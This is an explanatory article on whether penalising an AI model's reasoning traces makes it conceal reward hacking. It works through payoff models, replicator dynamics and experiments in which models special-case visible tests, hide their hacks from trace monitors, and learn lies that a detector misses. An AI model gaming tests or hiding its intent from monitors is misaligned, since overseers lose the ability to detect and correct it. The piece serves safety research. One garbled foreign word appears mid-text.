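# Does penalising an AI model's thoughts teach it to hide them? The evidence on the "most forbidden technique"

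## What is the "most forbidden technique", and what would it mean to validate the warning?

The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname in AI safety for training an AI system on what people learn by inspecting how it reasons. Usually, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developer has a second program check that reasoning for signs of cheating, and lowers the model's training reward when the program finds any. The warning that goes with the nickname is that the model will keep cheating but its written reasoning will no longer show it.

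The warning combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, though people in the field often repeat it as a single settled fact.

### Traces, rewards and monitors

A reasoning model is a language model that writes text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its final answer. On a programming task, the trace might contain an interpretation of the problem, a couple of abandoned ideas and a plan, while the final answer is the code. Developers read traces because the plan often appears in them in plain English. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models about to subvert a task often wrote "Let's hack" in their traces.

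Models of this kind learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest set-up the score depends only on the final output, but the update reaches further than the score. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common recipe: sample eight attempts at the same problem, score each on its output, and subtract the group's average. Attempt i, with reward R_i, then has the advantage

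A_i = R_i − (average reward of the group),

and that one number weights the update for every token (roughly, every word fragment) in the attempt. Say two attempts pass and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25. Every token of the two winners gets a push upwards of weight 0.75, and every token of the losers a push downwards of weight 0.25. This goes for the trace as much as for the code, although nobody graded the trace.

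Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task intends. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a small environment for studying it from basic Python problems. The model sees two unit tests, which run its code on sample inputs and check the results. The reward depends only on those two tests, and a third stays hidden. If the problem asks for the largest number in a list, for example, the visible tests might use [3, 9, 4] and [7, 2]. A correct program finds the maximum of any list, while a hack returns 9 for the first list and 7 for the second, and fails on others. Both programs earn the full reward, and only the hidden test distinguishes them.

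A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a trace or an output and flags misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues define two kinds. An output monitor receives the prompt and the final output. A trace monitor receives the prompt and the trace, and predicts, without seeing the output, whether it will have some property, such as special-casing the tests. Developers can also combine the two. OpenAI gave its monitor, a prompted copy of GPT-4o, both the model's actions and its trace, and it caught far more hacking than a monitor given only the actions.

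Adding the monitor to the reward is a small further step. Under a penalty on thoughts, an attempt gets a lower reward if its trace sets off the monitor.

An attempt can escape that penalty because the model solved the problem properly. If this becomes the pattern, the result is reform, and the misbehaviour itself gets rarer, as the developer wanted. But an attempt also escapes if the model hacked the tests and the trace gave the monitor nothing to flag. This is concealment, which many papers call "obfuscation". Any bland trace followed by a hack counts, whether or not the model intended to hide it. A developer who watches only the monitor will see the same falling curve in either case, a problem summed up in the title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026). A single training run can produce a good deal of both, and telling them apart takes an independent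 check, such as the hidden third test.

### The rule and its history

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Most Forbidden Technique* (12 March 2025) describes an AI system that produces a final output X by some method M, which people can analyse with a technique T to find out what the system is doing. The post gives this rule: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." For a reasoning model, X is the answer or the code, the trace is the readable part of M, and the monitor is T. Mowshowitz argues that developers depend on T to learn that a model is misbehaving. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer detect misbehaviour where they most need to.

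The three letters don't limit the rule to text. T could also be a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites the nickname and treats the danger as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

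Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument before the技术 had its name, in item 27 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, then added, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The first claim is less memorable than the second but more careful, because it allows for both effects and doesn't say how much of each to expect.

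Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, recalled discussing in 2023 whether training the bad thoughts out of a trace would simply yield obfuscated bad thoughts. The prediction therefore came before a prominent test of it, the OpenAI study of 10 March 2025 that prompted Mowshowitz's post. In that study, a model penalised for its thoughts hacked less often than an unpenalised one, but its hacks almost always went undetected. Mowshowitz praised the paper but said the result hardly changed his view, because he had already assumed roughly that. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz together as making a single simple argument, and accepts it for language models as developers now train them.

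OpenAI's own advice was narrower than the rule it inspired. OpenAI recommended against *strong* pressure applied *directly* to traces, and only until researchers understand the effects better. It even reported that light pressure could give more capable and better-aligned models, though it urged extreme caution there too. Mowshowitz's word is "never". (The same post goes on to call the optimisation pressure available from T precious and tells readers to use it wisely, which is an odd thing to say about something they must never use.)

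Mowshowitz regards keeping the monitor out of the reward formula as the easy part. He also counts any use of a monitor's findings as pressure if it affects this model or any other. In OpenAI's coding runs, for example, the model discovered two hacks during training that worked in nearly all of its environments, and staff patched the environments after noticing each one. They did not penalise the trace. But if staff find hacks by reading traces, they patch only the ones visible there, and any others go on earning reward. Over enough rounds, this could favour hacks that the monitor cannot find. OpenAI's researchers raised this worry about their own practice in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, though they thought the pressure was very slight and had seen no evidence of the effect.

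They listed other channels too. Users who can see a trace will rate the model partly on how the trace looks, and a company that wants to show traces to customers has a reason to train the model to keep them within its usage policies. On a strict reading, a developer who catches a model cheating by reading its trace and does anything about it has broken the rule a little. "Never" is therefore very hard to obey, and the argument shifts towards how much pressure is too much.

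Sources differ on what counts as "direct" pressure. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a July 2026 post, calls pressure direct only when the training algorithm can follow a gradient back through the detector itself. By that standard, even a plain penalty on thoughts is indirect, because it only changes the reward. Mowshowitz and OpenAI call pressure direct whenever the monitor's output is used in the reward.

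Training on X alone does not fully avoid the problem either. The update in the eight-attempt example changed the trace even though nobody graded it, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports concealment in models trained using only output monitors.

The rule spread despite this. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a researcher who objects to the blanket version, describes the rule as a common belief among people who work on the safety of advanced AI. It has also reached policy work. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) write as background that penalising specific content in a trace pressures models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. Their footnote for this claim points to the OpenAI study and one position paper.

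### Six claims under one name

Anyone who sets out to validate the warning has to decide which warning. At least six claims travel under the nickname:

1. A penalty on thoughts can produce concealment.
2. It usually does.
3. It does so at doses that occur in real training.
4. The habit carries over to tasks where no penalty ever applied.
5. The outcome is worse than leaving the thoughts alone.
6. The same holds for training on internal activations.

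Claim 1 is the easiest to establish. One well-run experiment is enough, as long as the experimenter can measure misbehaviour without relying on the monitor and includes a task-only arm (a comparison run with the same task reward but no penalty on thoughts).

Claim 2 is about frequency, which hand-picked demonstrations cannot establish. Researchers testing whether concealment is possible choose a task with an easy hack, which is sensible for claim 1 but tells us little about claim 2. In the OpenAI experiment, the penalty also came from a monitor that saw only the trace and none of the actions. OpenAI notes that the kind of hack it shows, in which the model guts a test while its trace looks harmless, was possible only for that reason. A developer whose monitor reads both might get a different result. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of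 Behavioral Control* summarises, distinguish cases where the reward on the trace and the reward on the output agree, conflict, or have no bearing on each other. If the outcome varies with that relation, whether concealment is the usual result depends heavily on which tasks a developer trains on.

It would still be reasonable to follow the rule based on claim 1 alone. OpenAI is uneasy about even light pressure because it is difficult in practice to measure when a model has begun to hide its intent. If concealment can happen and the developer might not notice, abstaining looks prudent. This reasoning supports caution, but it leaves open how often concealment happens.

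Claim 3 depends on the dose, which is the share of attempts that the penalty affects, times the size of its effect on the reward, times the amount of training. An accident that affects one attempt in a hundred, changes the reward by a tenth as much and lasts for a tenth of the run delivers one ten-thousandth (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1) of the dose in an experiment that penalises every attempt at full strength for the whole run. Mowshowitz thought that the harmful amount was "remarkably small". In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had found no clear reduction in monitorability (how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its trace). It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expected that enough pressure would do damage. A null result like this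 one does not refute claim 1, nor does even a dramatic laboratory demonstration of claim 1 establish claim 3.

Claim 4 concerns whether concealment spreads beyond the tasks where the penalty applied. A model might hide its hacks on the penalised coding tasks but remain fully readable everywhere else, in which case the developer can no longer rely on its reasoning traces for those tasks alone. If concealment spreads, a penalty in one small part of training could make a deployed agent's traces unreliable even on quite different work. An experiment that trains and tests on the same task cannot distinguish these cases. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* reports that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found concealment that generalised across tasks, but their training supervised only outputs, so the finding is indirect evidence for claim 4.

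Claim 5 is a comparison, and it can fail even where the first four claims all hold. Let h be the share of attempts in which the model misbehaves, and r the monitor's recall, the share of those attempts that it flags. The share of all attempts that are misbehaviour and escape the monitor is then

h × (1 − r).

In a hypothetical example, the hacking rate h is 60% and recall r is 90% without a penalty, so 6% of attempts are undetected hacks. If a penalty halves h to 30% but cuts r to 5%, undetected hacks rise to 28.5% of attempts.

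But if the monitor was poor to begin with, the same penalty, with the same concealment, does better than no penalty. Yan and Hewitt trained models on deliberately faulty rewards without penalising their thoughts, and their monitor flagged an average of only 18% of the hacking attempts. With that detection rate in the unpenalised case, 49.2% go undetected.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including the chance that a flagged hack leads a developer to the bug in the environment. Still, it shows that the harm a penalty can do depends on how much developers can learn from traces that haven't been penalised. Anwar and colleagues also found that concealment can arise with no pressure on the trace. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, responding to the OpenAI study in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, warned that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could keep its deception out of the trace whether or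 not anyone had trained against it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Davies and Bearman recount, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models.

People may assume claim 6 from the rule's general wording, but it needs its own experiments. *HackTrace* (2026) describes training a coding model with penalties based on different shortcut detectors. The model learned to evade a detector that relied on the wording of the text, while training with a detector that read activations left the lowest share of cheating, and that detector kept catching shortcuts. This is one result, and the paper leaves other models, benchmarks and adaptive attackers to later work.

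There are reasons to expect training against probes to differ somewhat from training against reasoning traces. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* points out that researchers can keep some probes out of training or fit new ones afterwards. Trace monitors, by contrast, all fail together once the relevant computation has left the text. Models can still learn to evade probes. Gupta and Jenner, whose work the same post discusses, trained models that did so, but their setup rewarded the behaviour the probes were meant to detect, so no model could have scored well without it.

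## Why would penalising bad thoughts produce hidden ones instead of better behaviour?

The argument for expecting concealment starts from what the reward pays for. Under a penalty on thoughts, each attempt earns

R = T − λF.

T is the task reward, which is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail. F is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. Some set-ups, including the recipe described in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, subtract a graded suspicion score instead, but the structure is the same. No term in the formula measures cheating, because a hack can earn T and F depends only on the text of the trace.

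A model can therefore get the task reward and avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by hiding its bad thoughts. Yudkowsky's item on MIRI's list describes both routes. Training favours whichever yields more reward, provided the model tries it often enough for the updates to strengthen it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A coding model has three strategies for a hard problem:

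- An honest solution passes the visible tests half the time, and the monitor never flags it.
- An open hack, with the plan written out in the trace, always passes, but the monitor flags it 90% of the time.
- An unspoken hack passes 85% of the time, since the model does slightly worse without writing out its plan, and the monitor flags it 5% of the time.

Each strategy's average payoff is its pass rate minus λ times its flag rate. The table gives the payoffs with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, and then with one assumption changed at a time.

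| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, and the hack needs open reasoning | Penalty of 1, and honest work passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Open hack | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unspoken hack | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| What pays most | Open hack | Unspoken hack | Honest solution | Honest solution |

Without a penalty, the open hack earns by far the highest reward. The penalty removes most of that reward but barely reduces the reward for the unspoken hack, which now ranks highest at 0.80, compared with 0.50 for honest work.

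If the hack needs open reasoning, so that it passes only 40% of the time when the model leaves the plan out, the hidden hack's payoff drops to 0.35. Switching to honest work then has the highest payoff, with the same monitor and the same penalty. The same is true if the problem is easier and honest work succeeds 90% of the time. In that case the penalty improves behaviour, because without it the open hack would still have a higher payoff than honest work (1.00 against 0.90).

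Raising the penalty can make honest work the best option, but the penalty has to be very large because the monitor catches so few unspoken hacks. With the original numbers, the open hack has the highest expected reward until λ reaches about 0.18, and the unspoken hack has the highest from there up to λ = 7. Honest work is the best option only above 7. False positives raise this threshold. If the monitor also flags 2% of honest attempts, the threshold is nearly 12. If it flags 5%, no penalty is large enough, because any penalty reduces the expected rewards of honest work and the unspoken hack equally.

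### What the warning depends on

In symbols, concealment pays more than reform when

q − λf > p,

where q is the unspoken hack's pass rate, f its flag rate and p the honest pass rate. (This ignores false positives. The unspoken hack must also beat the open one, which takes only a modest penalty.) The warning therefore depends on the hack staying profitable, on silence being cheap, and on the monitor being imperfect. The model also has to sample the unspoken hack at all, which the inequality leaves out.

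The gain from hidden special-casing comes from the task reward. If the visible tests caught special-casing, q would be close to zero and the model would gain nothing by hiding it. The gain also depends on how hard the honest alternative is, so a single training run could teach the model to stop special-casing on easy problems and to hide it on hard ones. An average over the whole run would obscure this difference.

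The harm comes more from conflict between the reward for reasoning and the reward for outcomes than from either reward alone. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this point in a comment quoted by *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post that surveys the arguments on both sides. He thinks feedback on reasoning alone is probably fairly safe but uncompetitive, while feedback on outcomes alone produces a lot of hacking that developers can see in the trace. He advises using one or the other, but not both. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly sort rewards by whether those on thoughts conflict with those on outputs.

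A model loses little by leaving a hack out of its written reasoning if it can carry out the hack without that text. Returning 9 for one test input and 7 for another takes almost no thought. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that many dangerous plans probably need a lot of step-by-step reasoning, and that current models can't do much of that without writing it down. If so, penalising thoughts might hide simple cheating but prevent elaborate plans. This can change as models improve. Once a model can work through an elaborate plan without writing it down, the same penalty might hide the plan instead of preventing it, even though the developer has changed nothing.

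In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda points out that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers happily do this to outputs, so he questions why thoughts should be special. The formula applies to both, and a penalty based on an imperfect reading of the code would also reward hacks that the reader misses. The difference is in how much hiding the evidence interferes with the hack. A hack has to appear in the code to pass the tests, so removing the evidence from the code means finding a different hack. It doesn't have to appear in the trace, so a model can often remove the evidence there with little effect on the hack.

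### How good the monitor has to be

With a penalty of 1, the unspoken hack is no longer worthwhile once the monitor flags more than 35% of such hacks. That is a modest rate for a monitor that can read the code as well as the trace. Josh Levy argues that OpenAI made concealment the easiest option by showing its monitor only the trace.

A fixed flag rate overestimates the monitor, though, because it assumes every unspoken hack is equally likely to be caught, and the model can learn which ones escape. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) has the closest published counterpart to the invented payoffs. It trained models with a lie detector that reads internal activations. A lie the detector missed scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie it caught −1.

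If the detector catches a share t of lies and the misses are random, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. Honesty should then earn more reward once the detector catches over a third of lies. In practice, the models that learned from their own sampled answers lied in response to the overwhelming majority of questions whenever the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave explain that such a model tries several answers to each question and gets direct feedback on which ones fool the detector. It can therefore learn to tell lies that the detector is more likely to miss than the average lie. As a result, a detector's accuracy before training can overstate how much it will deter lying, perhaps by a wide margin.

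Matt MacDermott illustrates the extreme case with a toy calculation. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer uses the test only to discard finished models, 9% of all models are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1), so half of those that pass are aligned. If the developer instead puts the test into the training objective, and models can easily get round it, the aligned share stays at about 10% and the test becomes worthless. MacDermott assumes that models can easily get round the test, but how easily they can do so for a given monitor and task is disputed.

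### Whether the model ever tries it

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does at least occasionally. If one attempt in a million is an unspoken hack and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that even one turns up. If none does, training can't reinforce the hack, however high its reward would have been.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post about which dispositions training is likely to leave in an AI system, argues that many current models probably finish training without learning various hacks that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them. One of the questions Kokotajlo listed to pursue after the OpenAI study was whether, in general, a model can permanently avoid a highly rewarded strategy if it never tries it.

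The rarity of unspoken hacks may not give much protection. A model that hacks openly already has most of what an unspoken hack requires, and its traces will vary in how much of the hack they mention. It also doesn't need to find the whole strategy at once. A footnote in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes how an undetected deceptive plan could arise by chance and then get reinforced. A partial version of such a plan might also earn slightly more reward, and training could build on it. Byrnes raises this as a problem for a design he considers more promising than ordinary language-model training.

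### Why reform may come first and concealment later

Mowshowitz expects that a model will typically start by hacking and getting caught. He thinks a little pressure will then teach it to avoid getting caught by not hacking, and a lot more will teach it to fool the monitor, which earns the most reward but is "a harder solution to find". In the OpenAI experiment, too, the penalty's benefits came early and the concealment came later.

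The order follows from how training makes strategies more common. In a simple model called the replicator equation, borrowed from evolutionary game theory, the share p_i of attempts that use strategy i changes at the rate

dp_i/dt = p_i × (R_i − average reward).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads faster if it earns a higher reward, and also if it is already common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a closely related law for ordinary gradient training on a mixture of policies, and notes that a variant, natural gradient ascent, gives exactly the replicator equation.

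Take the payoffs under a penalty of 1 from the worked example: 0.50 for honest work, 0.10 for the open hack and 0.80 for the unspoken one. Suppose that the model begins with 90% open hacks, 9.9% honest solutions and 0.1% unspoken hacks. The equation then gives these shares, with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Honest | Open hack | Unspoken hack | All hacking | Attempts the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
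| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 15% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.1% | 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 30 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99% | 5% |

At first, honest work increases more than the unspoken hack because it starts out 99 times as common, even though it earns less reward. By time 10, the penalty has cut hacking from 90% of attempts to 27%, and a developer who stops there has a much better model than the one they started with. But the unspoken hack has been gaining on honest work all along, and by time 20 it accounts for most attempts. The monitor's readings give no warning of this, falling from 12% to 4% while hacking triples.

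Ordinary gradient training can make the delay much longer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses a model that picks among a few options with fixed rewards. Each option has a score that sets its probability. The score moves at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage, so updates to a rare option are tiny however good it is. In one example, the options are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The score of the option worth 0.9 rises faster at first because the model chooses it five times as often as the best one. Standard training needs over 7,000 steps to get unstuck and move towards the best option.

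The equations closely match the case of reform and concealment. Open hacking dominates at the start, honest solutions are a decent and fairly common alternative, and unspoken hacks are rare but earn slightly more reward. A short experiment could end during the long middle stretch, and its results would look like reform. The long delay is also somewhat reassuring, since a real training run may end before concealment takes over. But a language model's strategies aren't separate from one another. An update that strengthens honest solutions also changes the weights that produce hacks, and could make unspoken hacks either rarer or more common than the equations imply.

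### An incentive is not a rate

The argument identifies the strategy that earns the most reward, but not how often training leads to it or how long that takes. Training stops after a finite number of steps, and models start from habits they learned from human text. For these reasons, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reward as a crucial but not overriding factor, and predicts that even highly capable AI systems will fall short of the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

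Developers often also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model drifts from its starting behaviour. The formula for R leaves this penalty out, but it can determine the outcome. Cundy and Gleave found that when the lie detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough KL penalty brought lying down towards zero, even though undetected lies still earned more reward than the truth.

Chance also affects the result. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* describes three runs that differed only in their random seed, all with a penalty on how early in the trace the model settled on its answer. By the end, the models hacked in 9%, 13% and 93% of attempts. With that much spread, nobody could have predicted a given run's result from the payoffs.

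### Could the penalty change what the model aims at?

A more fundamental objection is that training adjusts a single set of weights, which produces both the trace and the code, rather than choosing among three finished strategies. A penalty that makes a model less inclined to think "I could just special-case the tests" may also weaken whatever made hacking likely. One plausible mechanism is that the model writes its code after its trace and conditions on that trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes that safe-looking traces may make safe outputs more likely.

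Byrnes offers human compassion as a case where something like penalising thoughts works. People seem to feel rewarded or pained by what they *believe* about a friend's welfare, even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to the content of thoughts. On Byrnes's account, this doesn't simply teach people to believe comforting things, because the brain updates beliefs according to whether predictions come true, and reward changes only what the person wants. Language models have no such division, so the update that makes a model less inclined to hack can just as easily make it less inclined to mention hacking. This is why Byrnes accepts the simple argument for language models.

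The penalty discourages open hacking, but the reward does not distinguish between the two alternatives, which are solving the problem honestly and hacking without saying so. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem, where a pass earns 1 and a flag subtracts 1. Three attempts are honest solutions that pass, three are unspoken hacks that pass without a flag, and two are open hacks that pass but get flagged. The first six earn 1 each and the open hacks earn 0, so the average is 0.75. Training then reinforces every token of the honest solutions and the unspoken hacks with the same weight, 0.25.

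The objection could still be right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that several different motivations can fit the same rewarded behaviour equally well, so which one a model acquires depends on other things, such as its earlier training and which motivations are simplest to represent. A model that already had a strong tendency towards honest work might learn from the penalty to be more honest, while another might learn from the same rewards only to keep penalised thoughts out of its traces. Since the difference would come from how each model generalises and not from the reward, a developer would have to look for it in the model's behaviour.

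## How can an experimenter tell concealment from real improvement?

In an invented example, a coding model makes 1,000 attempts before training with a penalty on its thoughts and 1,000 afterwards. Before training, 400 attempts are hacks and the monitor flags 360 of them (90%). After training, 300 are hacks and the monitor flags 6 (2%). Flags have fallen by 98% but hacks by only 25%, and the number of hacks the monitor misses has risen from 40 to 294.

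An experimenter can't tell concealment from real improvement by counting flags alone. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, the number of flags equals the number of hacks times recall, so the same count can come from different combinations of the two. Six flags could mean 300 hacks and 2% recall, or 7 hacks and 86% recall, in which case the penalty would have largely worked. The 90% recall measured before training doesn't settle the question, because training may have lowered it.

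The experimenter therefore needs a way to label misbehaviour without the monitor. On programming tasks, hidden tests provide these labels, and an innocent-looking trace can't change the results.

Hidden tests can also mislabel programs. An honest program with a bug can pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one, and be counted as a hack. Yan and Hewitt trained comparison models on the correct reward, and 11% to 15% of the models' coding attempts still met the definition of hacking. A program that special-cases enough inputs could also pass every test, so the hack would be missed. These errors matter less when the experimenter compares two arms using the same tests, unless the penalty also makes the model's code buggier. Outside programming, good labels are harder to find. For one of their tasks, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, Anwar and colleagues had to rely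 on another language model to judge whether the translation kept the meaning.

With labels in hand, the experimenter can calculate the hack rate, recall and the false-positive rate (the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) combines the last two in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing, and coin-flipping scores 0.25. Here is the example again, with a false-positive rate of 5% added:

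| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | 40% | 30% |
| Recall | 90% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Total flags | 390 | 41 |
| Undetected hacks | 40 | 294 |
| g-mean² | 0.86 | 0.02 |

After training, 35 of the 41 flags are false alarms. Someone who checked the flagged traces by hand would find mostly honest work and might well conclude the model had really improved. Accuracy would also be misleading, because a monitor that never flagged anything would now be right 70% of the time.

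### One reading, two very different outcomes

The same problem occurred in the experiment whose runs varied widely with the random seed. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhe Zhou and Tianhua Tao trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 400 basic Python problems. They showed the model one test per problem, rewarded it for passing that test, and kept two more tests hidden.

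Their main monitor cuts the trace off partway, has the current model answer four times from that point, and counts how often those answers match the one the model eventually gave. A high score means the model had settled on its answer early. The monitor does not look for suspicious statements in the trace. The idea is that special-casing a single visible test takes no working out, so a model that plans to do it can settle on its answer almost immediately. One version of the score uses five cuts, and another saves compute by using a single cut a quarter of the way through. During training, an attempt lost reward if it scored above the average for its group of eight.

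Both scores looked respectable beforehand. Zhou and Tao checked them on 256 finished attempts, half of them hacks. Given a random hack and a random honest attempt, the five-cut score ranked the hack as more suspicious about 75% of the time and the one-cut score about 73%. (A language model that judged the text directly managed 50.5%, no better than chance, so they left it out of the training runs.)

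They then trained three models against each score, changing only the random seed, and measured hacking with the hidden tests:

| Penalty | Hack rate for each seed | Median suspicion score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Five-cut score | 16%, 94%, 88% | 0 in all three runs |
| One-cut score | 93%, 13%, 9% | 0 in all three runs |
| None (one run) | 98% | 1 |

All six penalised runs ended with a median score of zero, yet three of them hacked in nearly every attempt. Average scores were no better a guide to hacking. Among the one-cut runs, the one that hacked 93% of the time had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two. In the runs with heavy hacking, the models had learned to commit to an answer later in the trace, but that answer was still a hack.

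Zhou and Tao also trained three models against a probe that gave no useful signal during training. They had checked the probe at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it after an added question and answer about truthfulness. At that position its reading was around one billionth from the first recorded step, so the models can't have learned to fool it. All three ended up hacking in at least 95% of attempts. An experimenter who sees a reading near zero should check that the probe works before concluding that a model has either improved or learned to hide its hacking.

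A low hack rate can also mean that the model can no longer write working code. In the three runs with little hacking, between 42% and 56% of attempts failed even the visible test. Zhou and Tao read 90 of these failures and judged 88 to be real attempts at a general solution that contained errors. Of the attempts that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs with heavy hacking. This looks like honest work by a weak model. But an early run, which they discarded, would have had a hack rate of zero only because the model's output had collapsed and passed no tests. Experimenters should therefore report the honest pass rate next to the hack rate.

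The experiment provides good evidence that a low reading on the monitor used in training is compatible with almost any amount of hacking. With three seeds per penalty, it can't show how often each outcome occurs. It also doesn't establish that the penalty helped where hacking stayed low. The unpenalised comparison is a single run, and one of the five-cut models switched to heavy hacking only at step 96 of 120, so the others might have needed longer. Part of the zero reading also comes from the design, because the penalty always favours committing later than the rest of the group, which pushes scores down without any fixed target. The text-reading judge was never used in training, so the result applies only by analogy to the monitors that AI companies mostly use, which read the trace for signs of a plan.

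### An empty trace or a poor reader?

Once independent labels show that the monitor's recall has dropped, the experimenter needs to find out why. The trace may no longer contain anything about the hack, or it may contain plenty of evidence that the monitor misses. A better monitor helps only in the second case.

Anwar and colleagues give a mathematical account of the difference. The prompt X leads to the trace Z, and the two together lead to the output O. The property of interest, Y, might be whether the code special-cases the tests, and it depends only on the output and the prompt. They compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that sees the prompt and the trace. Reading the trace raises accuracy by an amount δ, where

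0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)).

I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the trace doesn't help any monitor predict Y. This follows because reading the trace can't raise the ideal monitor's accuracy by more than the total change in its probabilities for Y, and Pinsker's inequality limits that change in terms of I(Y;Z|X).

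The invented example shows how loose the limit is. Suppose all the problems are alike, there are no false alarms, and the flags capture everything the traces contain about hacking. Before training, a monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always predicting honest work, and it is right 60% of the time. With the traces it is right 96% of the time, a gain of 36 percentage points. After training, the figures are 70% and 70.6%, a gain of 0.6 points. The information the traces contain about hacking drops from 0.52 to 0.007 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The formula's limit on the gain is more than 100 points before training, which rules nothing out, and 12 points after it. The formula is therefore useful mainly when the traces contain almost no information about hacking.

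Another of their results bears on a common reassurance. People sometimes argue that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning must reveal what the model is doing. Anwar and colleagues split the information that the trace carries about the output into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The left side is all the information the trace carries about the output. On the right, the first term is the part about the property of interest, and the second is everything else. If the model needs its trace to do the task, the left side must be above zero, but all of the information could be in the last term. A trace might let a reader predict the program's structure and variable names but give no clue about whether it works for other inputs. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. *Chain of Thought Monitoring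 Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in practice, although it studied only harmless behaviours as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

In this framework, Y depends on the output, so an ideal monitor that could see the output would never need the trace. Real monitors are limited, though, and may find a plan in plain English much easier to recognise than its result in a long program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading traces worked substantially better than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting it tested. Anwar and colleagues also note that their framework may not cover properties of the model itself, such as whether it is aware of its situation.

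As for the poor reader, they divide its shortfall in two. The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to work out from the trace what the model will output. The *elicitation error* is its failure to judge whether a given output has the property, even if it knows what the output is. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

They expect elicitation error to be the bigger problem with current models, which aren't very good at reasoning in a private code.

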